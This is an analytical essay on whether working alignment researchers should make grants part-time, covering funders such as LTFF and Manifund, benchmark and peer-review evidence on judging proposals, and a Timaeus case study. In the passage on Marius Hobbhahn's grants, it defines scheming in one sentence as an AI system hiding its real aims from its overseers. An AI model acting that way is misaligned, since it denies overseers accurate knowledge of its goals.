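# Active alignment researchers as part-time grantmakers

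## Researchers who give out grants on the side

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, and to detect when they do not. AI companies pay for part of it. Independent researchers, students and young organisations mostly depend on grants from philanthropic donors, few of whom can judge the work themselves. Some of the people who choose grants for these donors are alignment researchers with full-time jobs, who spend a few hours a week or month reading proposals and making grants. The funders who have tried this arrangement disagree about whether it is a good use of a researcher's time.

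A researcher-grantmaker is a person whose main job is alignment research and who holds grant authority part-time. A person has grant authority if they can decide who receives a grant, or if their recommendations normally lead to payment. The definition includes recommendations because a charity or donor nearly always holds the money and has the final legal say. For example, when Manifund, a nonprofit that runs an online funding platform, launched its grant program in 2023, it promised to allocate about $2 million based on the recommendations of people it had picked.

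Several other roles resemble that of a researcher who makes grants part-time. A full-time grantmaker may know the research very well, but works mainly on investigating and making grants. Asya Bergal, a former researcher, was chairing a part-time grant fund in 2023, but this was a second grantmaking role alongside her full-time grantmaking job at Open Philanthropy, the large foundation now called Coefficient Giving. An outside reviewer gives an opinion and leaves the decision to others; the same fund had such advisers in 2020, alongside the managers who made its recommendations. A researcher who gives away personal savings fully controls the money and doesn't have to account to a donor for it, so most questions about delegated judgement do not arise.

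### Where the authority comes from

Four bodies supply most of the evidence on the arrangement, and they give an individual quite different amounts of power.

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) pooled donations and paid them out in small grants, which in its later years went mostly to work on risks from AI. EA Funds, its umbrella organisation, counts more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million. The fund had about five managers at a time, who evaluated applications as a team. In 2021 it began adding temporary guest managers, who were closely supervised at first. The team formally shared authority, but by 2023 a single manager evaluated most applications and the chair then reviewed them. In *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now*, Linch and calebp (2023) cited the managers' day jobs in the field as a reason to donate.

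The LTFF closed in August 2026. In EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, its departing head still defended its reliance on part-timers and gave other reasons for closing it. He and his colleagues had found more valuable things to do with their time, and the grants they liked best were often legally awkward for the parent charity. Some of the team will keep making grants part-time elsewhere. The successor, the Transformative AI Fund, has instead hired a full-time team.

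Manifund gives individuals the most freedom. Each of its regrantors receives a budget of someone else's money to grant at their own discretion, without needing a colleague's agreement. Budgets for 2025 started at $100,000, and typical grants run from $5,000 to $50,000. Manifund can get the money into a recipient's bank account within a week of the regrantor's recommendation.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises funding rounds in which evaluators, whom it calls recommenders, assess applications for wealthy donors. Twelve people did this in 2025 for a single donor, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, according to SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. The donor chooses how far to defer to each evaluator, and in at least one earlier round donors could also adjust the final amounts. An SFF evaluator therefore has only as much authority over grants as a donor gives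 them, though a trusted evaluator can have authority over far more money than a Manifund budget provides.

Lightcone Commons, which Oliver Habryka launched in 2026, works on the same principle and opens it to more donors. Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the discussion site LessWrong, and was an LTFF manager. He expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million, and its grants were settled by November. Donors keep full control of their money. Evaluators earn 2% of the money donors allocate on their advice, whereas the LTFF's managers in 2020 were volunteers. Donors can also give someone a budget for immediate, unilateral grants, much like a Manifund regrantor's.

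Some researchers now run small funds alone. Max Harms manages one for work on corrigibility, which means that an AI system lets people correct it or shut it down. In two rounds during 2026, he awarded $75,000 in prizes for existing research. *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work* (Harms, 2026) describes the choices as reflecting only his perspective.

### Who has held the role

The table lists the people mentioned most often in arguments about researcher-grantmakers. Their jobs have changed, so the last column gives the work they were doing around the time they made grants.

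| Person | Grantmaking role | Main job at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Neel Nanda | Manifund regrantor, 2024 to 2026 | Leads mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their answers, at Google DeepMind |
| Ethan Perez | Manifund regrantor, with grants in early 2026 | Leads an alignment team at Anthropic |
| Evan Hubinger | LTFF guest manager in 2021, then a permanent manager until some time before mid-2023; Manifund regrantor from 2023 | Research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), then research scientist at Anthropic |
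| Adam Gleave | LTFF manager, 2020 to 2022; later a Manifund regrantor, no longer active | PhD candidate in technical AI safety at UC Berkeley, then chief executive of the research nonprofit FAR.AI |
| Lauro Langosco | LTFF guest manager from 2023 | PhD student in AI safety at Cambridge |
| Lawrence Chan | LTFF guest manager from 2023 | Researcher at ARC Evals, a group that tested AI models for dangerous abilities |
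| Thomas Larsen | LTFF guest manager in 2023; Manifund regrantor, 2025 to 2026 | Head of the Center for AI Policy, then researcher at the AI Futures Project |
| Dan Hendrycks | Manifund regrantor, with a grant in January 2024 | Director of the Center for AI Safety |

Nanda, Perez, Hubinger, Langosco and Chan clearly fit the definition, as does Gleave in his first two years. The LTFF recruited him in 2020 because it wanted managers with strong backgrounds in AI safety research (Long-Term Future Fund, 2020). By the time he was a Manifund regrantor, he was running an organisation, which involves much besides research. Hendrycks is a similar case. Larsen had been an alignment research contractor at MIRI, but when he joined the LTFF he was working on policy and advocacy, and the AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a forecast of how AI development might go.

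Ryan Kidd is a less typical example because research is not his main job. He is chief executive of MATS, a program that trains new alignment researchers by pairing them with established ones. He is also one of the busiest regrantors, with 38 of the 146 grants in Manifund's 2025 cycle, nearly all for $10,000 or less. He meets more junior researchers than almost anyone, so his record is good evidence about how contact with the field affects a grantmaker's ability to find projects. But it is poor evidence about how much research time grantmaking takes up, because the hours he spends on grants don't come out of time for experiments.

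Evaluators in the large funding rounds also mostly fall outside the definition. The SFF's named recommenders for 2025 included Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz. The people Habryka first announced for Lightcone Commons were mainly writers and heads of organisations, and included Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest alignment researchers. Habryka separately listed people he hoped to recruit but who had not agreed, including Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who would both clearly fit the definition.

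### How much money is involved

By mid-2026, Manifund's regrantors had given away $5.1 million in 331 grants. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* counts 22 regrantors in all and lists every grant by name and amount. The 2025 cycle, which ran from April 2025 to June 2026, accounts for about $2 million of the total. Manifund counts 13 regrantors in that cycle.

Researchers directed between a little over a quarter and about 60% of the money, depending on who counts as a researcher. The lower figure includes only the two clearest cases, Nanda, whose 22 grants in the cycle came to about $450,000, with $200,000 of that going to a single organisation, and Perez, who gave $110,000. The higher figure adds Larsen, the independent researcher Richard Ngo, Joel Becker of METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluation group Apollo Research. People with other occupations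 directed the rest, among them a program manager, a former hedge fund manager and Manifund's own founder. A successful grant from the program is therefore evidence for researcher-grantmakers only if a researcher made it.

These sums are small compared with a large foundation's, but they are significant for the recipients, many of whom were asking for a few months' salary. A first grant often determines whether a project starts.

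Manifund has larger plans for 2026, but so far it has named only candidates, not a confirmed cohort. It would run a program much like the last one if it had $2 million, while $5 million would let it start 15 proven regrantors with $200,000 each and 20 others with $50,000 each. Its wish list includes Nanda, Hubinger, Perez, Hendrycks, Larsen, Gleave and Kidd. Many people on the list have said yes, though Manifund hasn't said which, and it doesn't yet know whether many others are interested.

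One change in the plan blurs the line between regranting and private giving. Employees of AI companies have become rich enough that Manifund now wants them to put up part of their own budgets, and its *Why self fund your regranting* invites anyone with at least $50,000 to donate to join using only personal money. A researcher who accepts that offer gets help with contracts and payments, and the company of other regrantors, but is a donor spending only their own money. If someone else provides half the budget, the usual questions about judgement and conflicts of interest apply to that half.

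### The argument in four premises

The people who defend the arrangement seldom set their case out in order. Put together from what they have written, it runs as follows.

1. Working researchers have better technical judgment than the people who would otherwise decide. Technical judgment is the ability to tell, from a proposal and its author, whether the research is likely to work and to matter.
2. They also hear of better projects, through field contact: knowledge of people and projects gained by working among them. Grantmakers call the resulting supply of opportunities "dealflow".
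3. The improvement in how the money is spent is worth more than the research they give up to spend it.
4. Their conflicts of interest, meaning ties or stakes that could sway a decision for reasons other than a project's merit, are manageable.

Some active alignment researchers should make grants part-time. This does not imply that most should, or that full-time grantmakers are unnecessary.

The first two premises can partly substitute for each other. A researcher with ordinary judgement who hears about a good project six months before anyone else may still make an excellent grant. The third and fourth have no substitute. The third depends on the required gain, which is the fraction by which a researcher must improve the value of the money they direct to make up for the lost research time. For example, someone who gives up $10,000 worth of research to direct $100,000 must make that money do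 a tenth more good than it otherwise would. The fourth is hard to satisfy because the field is small and applicants are often the grantmaker's friends or former colleagues. Grantmakers usually handle these conflicts by withdrawing from the decision (recusal) or by stating the conflict and taking part anyway (disclosure).

Manifund's defence relies on a weaker claim than the first premise. It argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will beat a professional grantmaker's last $100,000. If that is right, a researcher doesn't have to be the better grantmaker overall. They only need to know of a few projects that the professional would have missed or reached too late, and to stop when those run out. This argument supports giving small budgets to many people, but not asking a researcher to work through many applications from strangers, which the LTFF asked its managers to do.

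The first two premises also don't fully support the conclusion. They show that a researcher's knowledge should inform the decision, but the researcher could provide it as advice. A full-time grantmaker can ask Nanda about a proposal and leave him free for the rest of the week. Giving him the authority is justified only if something is lost when he passes his view to someone else. EA Funds' closing statement suggests this might be conviction, because grantmakers without years of experience in an area rarely understand it deeply enough to become convinced of an idea that others overlook or look down on. A cautious grantmaker may well discount a researcher's enthusiasm for an odd project. That is plausible for unusual work, but much less so for a competent proposal in an established line of research, where the grantmaker and the researcher would probably agree.

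## How much technical judgment a working researcher adds

The case for researcher-grantmakers starts from the claim that they judge proposals better than whoever would otherwise decide. A researcher adds something when nobody else has time to read the proposal, and grantmaking staff can be scarce. In September 2023, Open Philanthropy had one person working full-time on technical AI safety grants. The claim is harder to defend when the alternative is a competent full-time grantmaker who used to do research and has read the same proposal.

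A grantmaker mainly needs to be good at judging other people's proposals, which is a different ability from doing good research or choosing one's own next experiment. Defenders of the arrangement usually point to the researcher's own work as evidence of good judgement, which conflates the three. Doing good research includes finding a problem, running the experiments, noticing when a result is wrong and explaining the work to others. Choosing the next experiment is one part of that job, and the researcher does it knowing everything about the previous experiment and often gets an answer within days. Judging a proposal means predicting what someone else will achieve over several months, from a few pages and whatever one knows about them, with little chance to steer the work once it starts.

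### Who should fund a technical field

In *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, by Linch, calebp and colleagues (2023), someone asked what the fund wanted in its next chair. Linchuan Zhang, an LTFF manager who writes online as Linch, put deep technical knowledge, especially of alignment, at the top of his list, along with reliability and good general judgement. As he understood the history of new scientific fields, the people who funded them well were usually quite good at the science but not among its very best scientists. He wanted someone who could quickly and broadly understand what was going on, because he feared that mediocre scientists or non-technical people would otherwise end up setting the research agenda.

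Zhang said he hadn't studied the question, and he gave no examples, so his account of the history is weak evidence. His reasoning is still plausible. A funder who can't follow the work has to rely on signs of quality such as a famous supervisor, a well-known employer or a confident writing style, and an applicant with an unusual idea may have none of them.

But his argument supports less than defenders of researcher-grantmakers need. Someone who did alignment research for four years and then became a full-time grantmaker would meet his standard. And if grantmakers needn't be the very best scientists, the argument gives no special reason to take time from people like Nanda and Perez, whose research is probably worth the most.

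### What ten researchers made of the same proposals

The most direct evidence on how well alignment researchers judge proposals comes from *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which tested whether AI models could pick the better of two AI safety proposals. The test first required finding out what experienced researchers thought. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 research questions, most of them from real projects that full-time researchers had pitched to fellows at Anthropic.

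They recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety. Four of the ten read the three proposals for each question, gave each proposal an overall score from 1 to 5, and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. These four then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

On a first reading, when one researcher preferred a proposal, researchers in the other pair shared the preference 53% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. Discussion alone didn't improve agreement, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement was clearly better than chance, at 68%, only for preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence after the discussion, and these made up less than a fifth of the comparisons.

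Baig and colleagues built their benchmark from the clearest cases. They kept a pair of proposals only if one researcher had strong confidence in both judgements after discussion and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs. This left 92 pairs, drawn from 50 proposals.

Most of these pairs combined proposals written for different questions, and often no other researcher had scored both. The estimate of agreement used a score for each proposal from researchers who had not discussed it with the person whose preference set the label. The higher-scoring proposal matched the label 77% of the time. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

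In August 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' labels 60% of the time. The other models scored about 41% or higher, and none was clearly better than guessing. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although it was one of the strongest models at the time on general tests of AI agents.

With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points in either direction, so their ranking is unreliable. Part of the gap between models and researchers comes from the design of the test. The models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its original question, although judges were instructed not to focus on this. On the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, Fable 5 scored 69%.

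### From agreement to accuracy

Nobody has carried out these proposals to see which would have produced better research, so the 77% measures how often researchers agree with each other. Estimating how often they are right requires some assumptions. Suppose one proposal in each pair is better, every researcher picks it with the same probability *p*, and their mistakes are independent. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². If that equals 77%, *p* is about 87%.

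The table applies the same formula to the other results. The last column assumes that one of two projects is worth twice as much as the other, and shows how much better than a coin toss a judge with that accuracy would do when choosing between them.

| Judgements compared | Agreement | Implied accuracy | Gain over a coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% | 62% | 8% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% | 80% | 20% |
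| The 92 clearest pairs | 77% | 87% | 24% |

Accuracy could well be lower, because the researchers' mistakes are probably not independent. All ten came from MATS or from one research centre, Constellation, and they have presumably read many of the same papers. They could therefore agree with each other in underrating an unusual line of work.

In other ways the task was harder than a grantmaker's. The researchers had 90 minutes for fifteen proposals, or six minutes each, and a commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* doubted that this sort of set-up allowed a considered opinion. A model had written every proposal, so the researchers couldn't use knowledge of the applicant. Baig and colleagues had also filtered out the weakest proposals beforehand, whereas a real pile of applications includes some that any competent reader would reject.

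The larger problem for the case for researcher-grantmakers is that the test compared researchers with a coin toss, a very weak baseline, and included no full-time grantmakers. Suppose a full-time grantmaker would pick the better of two projects 70% of the time and a researcher 80%. If the better project is worth twice as much as the other, the researcher's choices are worth only about 6% more than the grantmaker's. That is less than the 10% gain needed by the researcher in the earlier example, who gave up $10,000 of research to direct $100,000. If the better project is worth ten times as much, the researcher's advantage is about 12%, which is enough. So the value of a modest advantage in judgement depends a great deal on how unequal the projects are.

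### Reviewers in other fields

Experts in other fields also disagree about proposals. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier and colleagues (2018) had 43 reviewers assess 25 applications in a close imitation of the US National Institutes of Health's review process. On average, two scores for the same application were no closer together than two scores for different applications. Reviewers also differed in how they turned the weaknesses they listed into a score.

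However, the NIH had eventually funded all 25 projects, 16 at the first attempt and nine after revision, so the reviewers were trying to distinguish among good applications. Using real review scores from the NIH and another American organisation, Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021) showed in *When Zero May Not Be Zero* that measured agreement can easily fall to zero when a study includes only the top applications, even if reviewers agree fairly well across the full range.

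NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, has run a similar test on researchers whose work is much closer to alignment. In 2014 it sent 166 papers to two separate committees, which reached different decisions on about a quarter of them. More than half of the papers that one committee accepted were rejected by the other. The conference repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers and got similar results.

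Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who had organised the 2014 test, later found no correlation between its scores and citations among the accepted papers (*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, 2021). A grantmaker has less to judge from than these reviewers did, because they read finished papers and a grantmaker has only a plan.

Expert reviewers seem able to identify clearly weak work, but one expert's preference between two decent proposals is weak evidence of which is better. This matters more for the LTFF than for Manifund. An LTFF manager had to decide on every application assigned to them, including the many on which they had no strong view. A Manifund regrantor can fund the few projects they feel strongly about and ignore the rest, and the researchers in *TASTE* clearly agreed more often than chance only when they were strongly confident.

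The 68% figure is for researchers who were strongly confident after talking to another researcher. When they were strongly confident before the discussion, the figure was only 59%. An hour's conversation with a colleague before each grant would probably improve a regrantor's choices.

### Why skill at experiments may not carry over

AI models now do much better at choosing experiments than at judging proposals. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested models and 24 experts, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, on eight open-ended machine-learning tasks, such as choosing training data and making models resist hostile prompts. The expert or model decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a separate AI agent wrote the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing time on one high-end chip.

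Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempt at each task, meaning it needed less than half the computing time to reach the same score. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with a human expert.

The two abilities can differ widely. Claude Opus 5, an earlier model, roughly matched the best human attempts on four of these tasks but did about as well as guessing in *TASTE*. People may be less uneven, because researchers often develop both abilities over the same years of work. Still, someone who is excellent at choosing their own experiments may not be excellent at choosing other people's projects.

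One likely reason is feedback. Scoring a solution in *TasteVal* typically took under ten minutes, so it was soon clear when an idea was bad. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by half or more, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. Grantmakers get very little feedback. A funded project may take a year to produce anything, and the grantmaker seldom learns what a rejected project would have achieved.

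*TasteVal* also gave every participant a problem to solve, so it didn't test whether they could pick one worth solving. Two other benchmarks suggest that choosing a problem is a separate skill from working out a good method. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared work by new models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions.

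*IdeaTaste* (2026) reports nearly the opposite weakness. It compares more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with the work that four research communities later published. The models chose the same tasks and broad methods as the researchers but rarely the same concrete approaches. The two results are compatible because Hall and Myers assessed quality, while *IdeaTaste* measures resemblance to later work. A grantmaker has to assess both the choice of problem and the method, and skill at one doesn't guarantee skill at the other.

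### What active research keeps up to date

Baig and colleagues recorded the researchers' discussions and classified the causes of their disagreements, which suggests where recent research experience could help. In 23% of cases, the researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as how widely a technique would work. In another 9%, one of them didn't know about relevant earlier work. Active research should help with both causes, which together account for about a third of the disagreements. But everyone in the study already had research experience in the field and still expected different results.

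Another 28% came from misreadings, confusing text and uncertainty about whether a proposal answered its question. Anyone who reads carefully can avoid some of these. A further 21% arose because the researchers weighted importance, novelty and the chance of success differently, which more experiments would not settle.

Some of what a researcher knows goes out of date quickly. On the four tasks mentioned above, Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, was about a seventh as efficient as the best human attempts. Opus 5 had matched them by the following summer. A grantmaker who last ran experiments in late 2025 and hasn't worked with newer models could badly misjudge how much one applicant can do in six months, and might pay someone's salary for work that an AI agent could finish in a week.

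Other knowledge lasts much longer. The strongest human participants in *TasteVal* began by measuring how much results varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored improvements smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated experiments to measure it. Someone who has learned this habit can use it to find the flaw in a proposal years after leaving research. Former researchers can also still spot a missing comparison, or a plan that will take three times as long as the applicant thinks.

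A working researcher's advantage over a former one is probably greatest for experiments on current models and smaller for theoretical work. It's also mostly limited to the researcher's own area, since someone who spends all week on interpretability isn't necessarily up to date on methods for containing an untrustworthy AI system. A full-time grantmaker who talks to researchers all week may know more about the field as a whole.

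Baig and colleagues noticed that their researchers sometimes rated proposals outside their own areas, and they recommend organising future studies around narrower expertise. Grant programs could organise their reviews the same way, although specialists may favour their own areas.

### Skills that research does not teach

Some critics think AI safety funders have plenty of technical knowledge but lack the ordinary skills of grantmaking. They point out that most of these grantmakers learned the job from one another, after careers in research or in organisations linked to effective altruism, and that very few had worked at a traditional foundation. Staff at such foundations often publish what they are looking for, score applications against written criteria and later check whether recipients did what they promised. They also know how to examine a budget, check references and tell whether an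 organisation is well managed.

Most researchers have little training in any of this, and how much that matters depends on the grant. If one person wants six months' salary, the budget is simple, there is nobody to manage, and a call to a former supervisor is most of the checking anyone could do. A new organisation with employees can easily fail because of poor management even if its research plan is excellent, and a researcher may not notice the warning signs. Regrantors do fund organisations, as Nanda did with nearly half of his money in the 2025 cycle.

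Written criteria could help when grantmakers disagree about how much weight to give novelty or importance, because the grantmakers would have to settle the weights before seeing the applications. But the critics may expect too much from written criteria. The researchers in *TASTE* all used the same written scoring guide, yet on a first reading they agreed little more often than chance. Scoring systems work best when there are things to count, and a proposal for early alignment research contains few of them.

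Checking budgets and references is more straightforward and requires no knowledge of alignment. A researcher can leave it to someone else, as Manifund's regrantors already leave contracts and payments to its staff.

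## Finding projects through contact with the field

A grantmaker can choose only among the projects they know about, and contact with the field helps them learn of projects that aren't advertised. Suppose ten applications arrive and the best is worth 3, on a scale where an average grant is worth 1. Someone with perfect technical judgment would pick that one. A less accurate judge who also knows of an unadvertised project worth 10 will probably do better, even if they misrank half the applications.

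The Future Fund, backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, looked for this knowledge before Manifund did. It set up a regranting program in 2022 to find people with great grant ideas that the fund's own staff were likely to miss.

### How a working relationship becomes a grant

Researchers who make grants often begin finding projects through mentoring. In the winter of 2022–23, MATS had 17 mentors for 58 fellows, who worked online for six weeks and then together in Berkeley for two months. In that time a mentor learns things an application rarely contains, such as whether someone notices their own mistakes and what they do when an experiment fails. The fellow may not have published anything yet, so another funder would have little evidence beyond the fellow's own account.

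The mentor can then invite an application, or quickly approve one that would take a stranger weeks to check. Invitations also reach people who hesitate to ask. In October 2023, Joel Becker learned that Rob Long, an expert on AI consciousness, had experiments ready to run but wasn't sure whether to ask AI companies for a desk and access to their models. Becker gave him $7,200, which paid for five weeks of research, time Long would otherwise have spent applying for jobs. A year later Long founded Eleos AI, which according to Manifund has raised more than $2 million and carried out welfare evaluations of Claude Opus 4.

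A public grant can also bring in larger funders. *What makes a good "regrant"?* (Richardson, 2025), a review of Manifund's own program, describes how Nanda and Kidd gave $9,000 towards a survey of AI safety research. Someone at Open Philanthropy then read about the project in a Manifund post, and the foundation added $5,000. Other donors gave $12,000. Nanda was later less sure than Richardson that the grant had been particularly good. Other funders could see that a respected researcher had given money, but they may not have known how confident he was.

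People can find projects through contact with the field without doing research themselves. Becker was a regrantor in 2023, two years before he joined METR. Manifund (2025) prefers regrantors whose day job is closer to managing than to research, because managers come across more leads. Researchers have a clear advantage mainly when they have supervised the applicant, because they know how good the applicant's work is as well as what the applicant is planning.

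### The grant to Timaeus

Manifund's best-known success began with Hubinger's work as a mentor. Jesse Hoogland was a fellow in Hubinger's group at MATS, according to his MATS profile. In 2023, he and three colleagues proposed six months of work on developmental interpretability, which studies how structure forms inside a neural network as it trains. They expected much of this structure to appear in abrupt changes and hoped finding those changes would make the finished network easier to understand.

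Four regrantors gave the team $143,200 that August. Hubinger gave the most, and Kidd, Rachel Weinberg and Marcus Abramovitch contributed the rest. Richardson considers this the ideal use of regranting because donors could see for themselves that Hubinger was a good researcher, but they needed him to tell them about Hoogland.

The team became an organisation, Timaeus, in October 2023 and soon received about $455,000 through the SFF. Open Philanthropy gave it roughly $3.5 million in 2025. In June 2026 it merged into Resolution, a new nonprofit that also drew founders from the UK government's AI Security Institute. Coefficient Giving then granted Resolution $160 million, its largest grant for AI safety so far.

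Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) treats the regrantors' money as if it had been an investment in a startup:

1. Timaeus raised $599,700 from all sources in 2023.
2. Manifund credits Timaeus with 20% of Resolution's grant, which is $32 million.
3. $32 million is about 53 times $599,700.
4. The regrantors' $143,000, multiplied by 53, comes to $7.6 million. This is more than the $5.2 million that Manifund's regranting program had cost up to then.

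Manifund's 20% figure is cautious. Four of the seven founders Resolution lists came from Timaeus. Manifund had the impression that Timaeus supplied about half the team, but chose a lower figure in case Geoffrey Irving, formerly the institute's chief scientist, deserved much of the credit.

Manifund was less cautious elsewhere. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that only $108 million is guaranteed, while the other $52 million depends on hiring and how much computing the organisation needs. Manifund also assumed that Timaeus "sold" the same share of its impact every year, but left out dilution. In a startup, each new group of investors reduces the share earlier investors hold. If funders in 2024, 2025 and 2026 had each taken 20%, the 2023 funders would have kept 0.8³, or about 51%, of their original share.

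The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to Manifund's calculation | Growth | Value of the $143,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53-fold | $7.6 million |
| Timaeus gets half the credit | 133-fold | $19.1 million |
| Only the guaranteed $108 million counts | 36-fold | $5.15 million |
| Later funders take 20% in each of three years | 27-fold | $3.9 million |

Whether this grant repaid the whole program therefore depends on assumptions that nobody can check.

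### Money raised and research done

A larger problem is that the calculation measures impact by money raised. Investors value a startup by its expected profits, but a grant is a cost. If two teams did equally good research and one needed ten times as much money, Manifund's method would rate the expensive team ten times higher.

The $160 million is still some evidence of quality, because a funder with specialist staff thought the team deserved it. But it isn't independent of the regrantors' opinion. Hoogland is "pretty sure" that Manifund's public support helped Timaeus win money from the SFF and others. The more an early grant influences later funders, the less their funding shows that the early grant was a good choice.

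The research itself would be better evidence. Richardson, who admits he isn't well placed to judge the field, points to numerous papers and thinks the central idea about abrupt changes has held up. A later project has a more mixed record. Timaeus' *Final update and close-out (August 2026)* (2026) reports on four studies for which the organisation had asked Manifund's donors for $670,000 and received $80,680. Timaeus never did one of the studies. For another, it didn't build the planned detector for hidden triggers in AI models, though someone else independently completed a similar project. The other two led to papers, partly on different questions from the original ones. These results are fairly normal for research, especially with 12% of the requested money, but a 53-fold return doesn't reflect any of them.

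### Whether others would have paid

Timaeus probably would have found money without the regrantors. According to its Manifund proposal, the team had already sent similar but broader requests to the SFF and to Lightspeed Grants, a parallel program with much the same funders. The team wasn't obscure, either. It had run a conference with about 40 people in person and 140 online and published its research agenda, and one member, Daniel Murfet, was a mathematics professor with dozens of papers. Richardson concedes that the later funding was probable anyway.

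The regrantors therefore most likely let the work start several months sooner, which Hoogland confirms. Manifund thinks that head start is worth a great deal while AI advances so quickly, but it is worth much less than the whole of Timaeus. If there was a one in ten chance that the team would otherwise have given up, removing that risk was worth a tenth of $7.6 million, or $760,000, on Manifund's own measure. That is still five times what the grant cost, but only about 15% of the regranting budget.

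The calculation also doesn't account for how early the regrantors gave. Manifund treated all the money from 2023 as a single funding round, so a dollar from Hubinger in August grows as much as a dollar from the SFF months later. The announcement by the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) lists $426,000 for Timaeus through its own process and $29,400 through Lightspeed. Multiplied by 53, these grants are worth about $24 million, more than the $21.3 million that the two programs together expected to pay out to everyone in that round. By Manifund's method, funders who waited for applications and compared them in a committee also made back their entire budget from Timaeus alone.

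### One winner among 331 grants

Manifund expects a few grants to produce most of the value, so it makes sense to look at its best ones. If failed grants lose only the money spent on them, one very large success can make up for the rest. But one success is weak evidence that the regrantors can find another. Even if success on this scale were pure luck and came once in every 331 grants on average, a program that made 331 grants at random would have a 63% chance of funding at least one.

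Manifund does have other successes to show. It chose them with hindsight, however, after asking an AI model to rank its past grants by how they had turned out, and several have little to do with researchers' contacts:

- Neuronpedia, whose interpretability tools Google DeepMind and Anthropic now use, began as a $2,500 proposal that its developer posted on Manifund's site. Abramovitch and Austin Chen of Manifund, neither of them an alignment researcher, supplied its first money.
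- Apollo Research received $335,000 from Hubinger and two other regrantors in 2023, but only after it had raised $2 million from Open Philanthropy and the SFF.
- ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, got its first outside funding from Becker and Hubinger. It had been running on $35,000 a year and now has five full-time staff. Becker thought other philanthropists avoided the subject out of political caution and lack of expertise.

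ChinaTalk is a good example of a gap that someone with the right knowledge could fill, though that knowledge was more about philanthropists' habits than about alignment research. A convincing test would compare every regrant from one year with another fund's grants of similar size, and count results instead of money raised. Manifund has published the list of grants needed for this comparison, but has not published the comparison itself.

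### The first $100,000

Manifund expects many people's first $100,000 of grants to be better than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000, because where a grantmaker lives, whom they know and what they understand limit which projects they can find. Many other people each know of a few good projects. To find more projects, a foundation has to hire, train and manage staff, while Manifund can give one more person a budget and increase it if the grants go well.

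For the argument to hold, the regrantor has to know of projects that are better than the professional's weakest grants and that the professional wouldn't have funded anyway. Let *r* be the good that a dollar does in the regrantor's projects, *m* the good it does in the professional's last few grants, and *q* the chance that the professional would have funded the regrantor's choice. If they would have, the regrant only frees the professional's money for another grant worth *m*, and nothing is gained. The average gain per dollar is therefore

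(1 − *q*) × (*r* − *m*).

If the regrantor's projects are twice as good as the professional's last grants, and the professional would have missed them all, the gain is 100%. If the professional would have funded half of them, the gain is 50%. If the professional would have funded nine in ten, the gain is 10%, which only just justifies the researcher's time in the earlier example.

The chance that a professional grantmaker would have funded the project anyway is probably low for small or unusual grants. Longview, which advises large donors and makes grants, rarely considers anything under $200,000. The chance is higher for established organisations, and Richardson criticises several large regrants partly for this reason. One was Gleave's $100,000 for SaferAI, a French group that works on AI risk management and already had several funders. Gleave defended the grant because SaferAI couldn't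 take Open Philanthropy's money and had few other options. He had learned about the group's options by working in the field, and couldn't have learned the same from a list of its existing funders.

Regrantors can also run out of good projects before spending their budget. Marius Hobbhahn wanted to fund individuals who study scheming, in which an AI system hides its real aims from the people overseeing it. In December 2025 he still had about $50,000 left, and he gave half of it to Lightcone Infrastructure, which he said wasn't the kind of thing he had meant to fund. Manifund lists about $83,000 in grants from him in the 2025 cycle. He ran out of either good scheming projects or time to look for them before he had spent $100,000. A smaller budget than Manifund's usual one may suit a researcher with a narrow specialism.

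A project may also lack money because other funders found a serious flaw in it. Nanda considered this before he gave $60,000 to a fellowship for people who write about AI, and concluded that existing funders had overlooked it. A regrantor with few contacts may mistake a rejected project for an overlooked one because they don't know the other funders well enough to ask.

### People whom nobody on the inside knows

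Rebecca Kagan, a former LTFF manager, thought that reliance on contacts had made the fund insular. She was responding in August 2023 to *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (abergal, 2023), Asya Bergal's account of her time as the fund's chair. According to Kagan, managers had very little time, so they relied on their personal networks and other people's impressions of applicants. Known applicants were much more likely to get money. The fund easily funded people from effective altruism and the LessWrong rationalist community, but it was much less likely to notice promising people outside those circles. Among other remedies, she suggested hiring managers with more time and less expertise.

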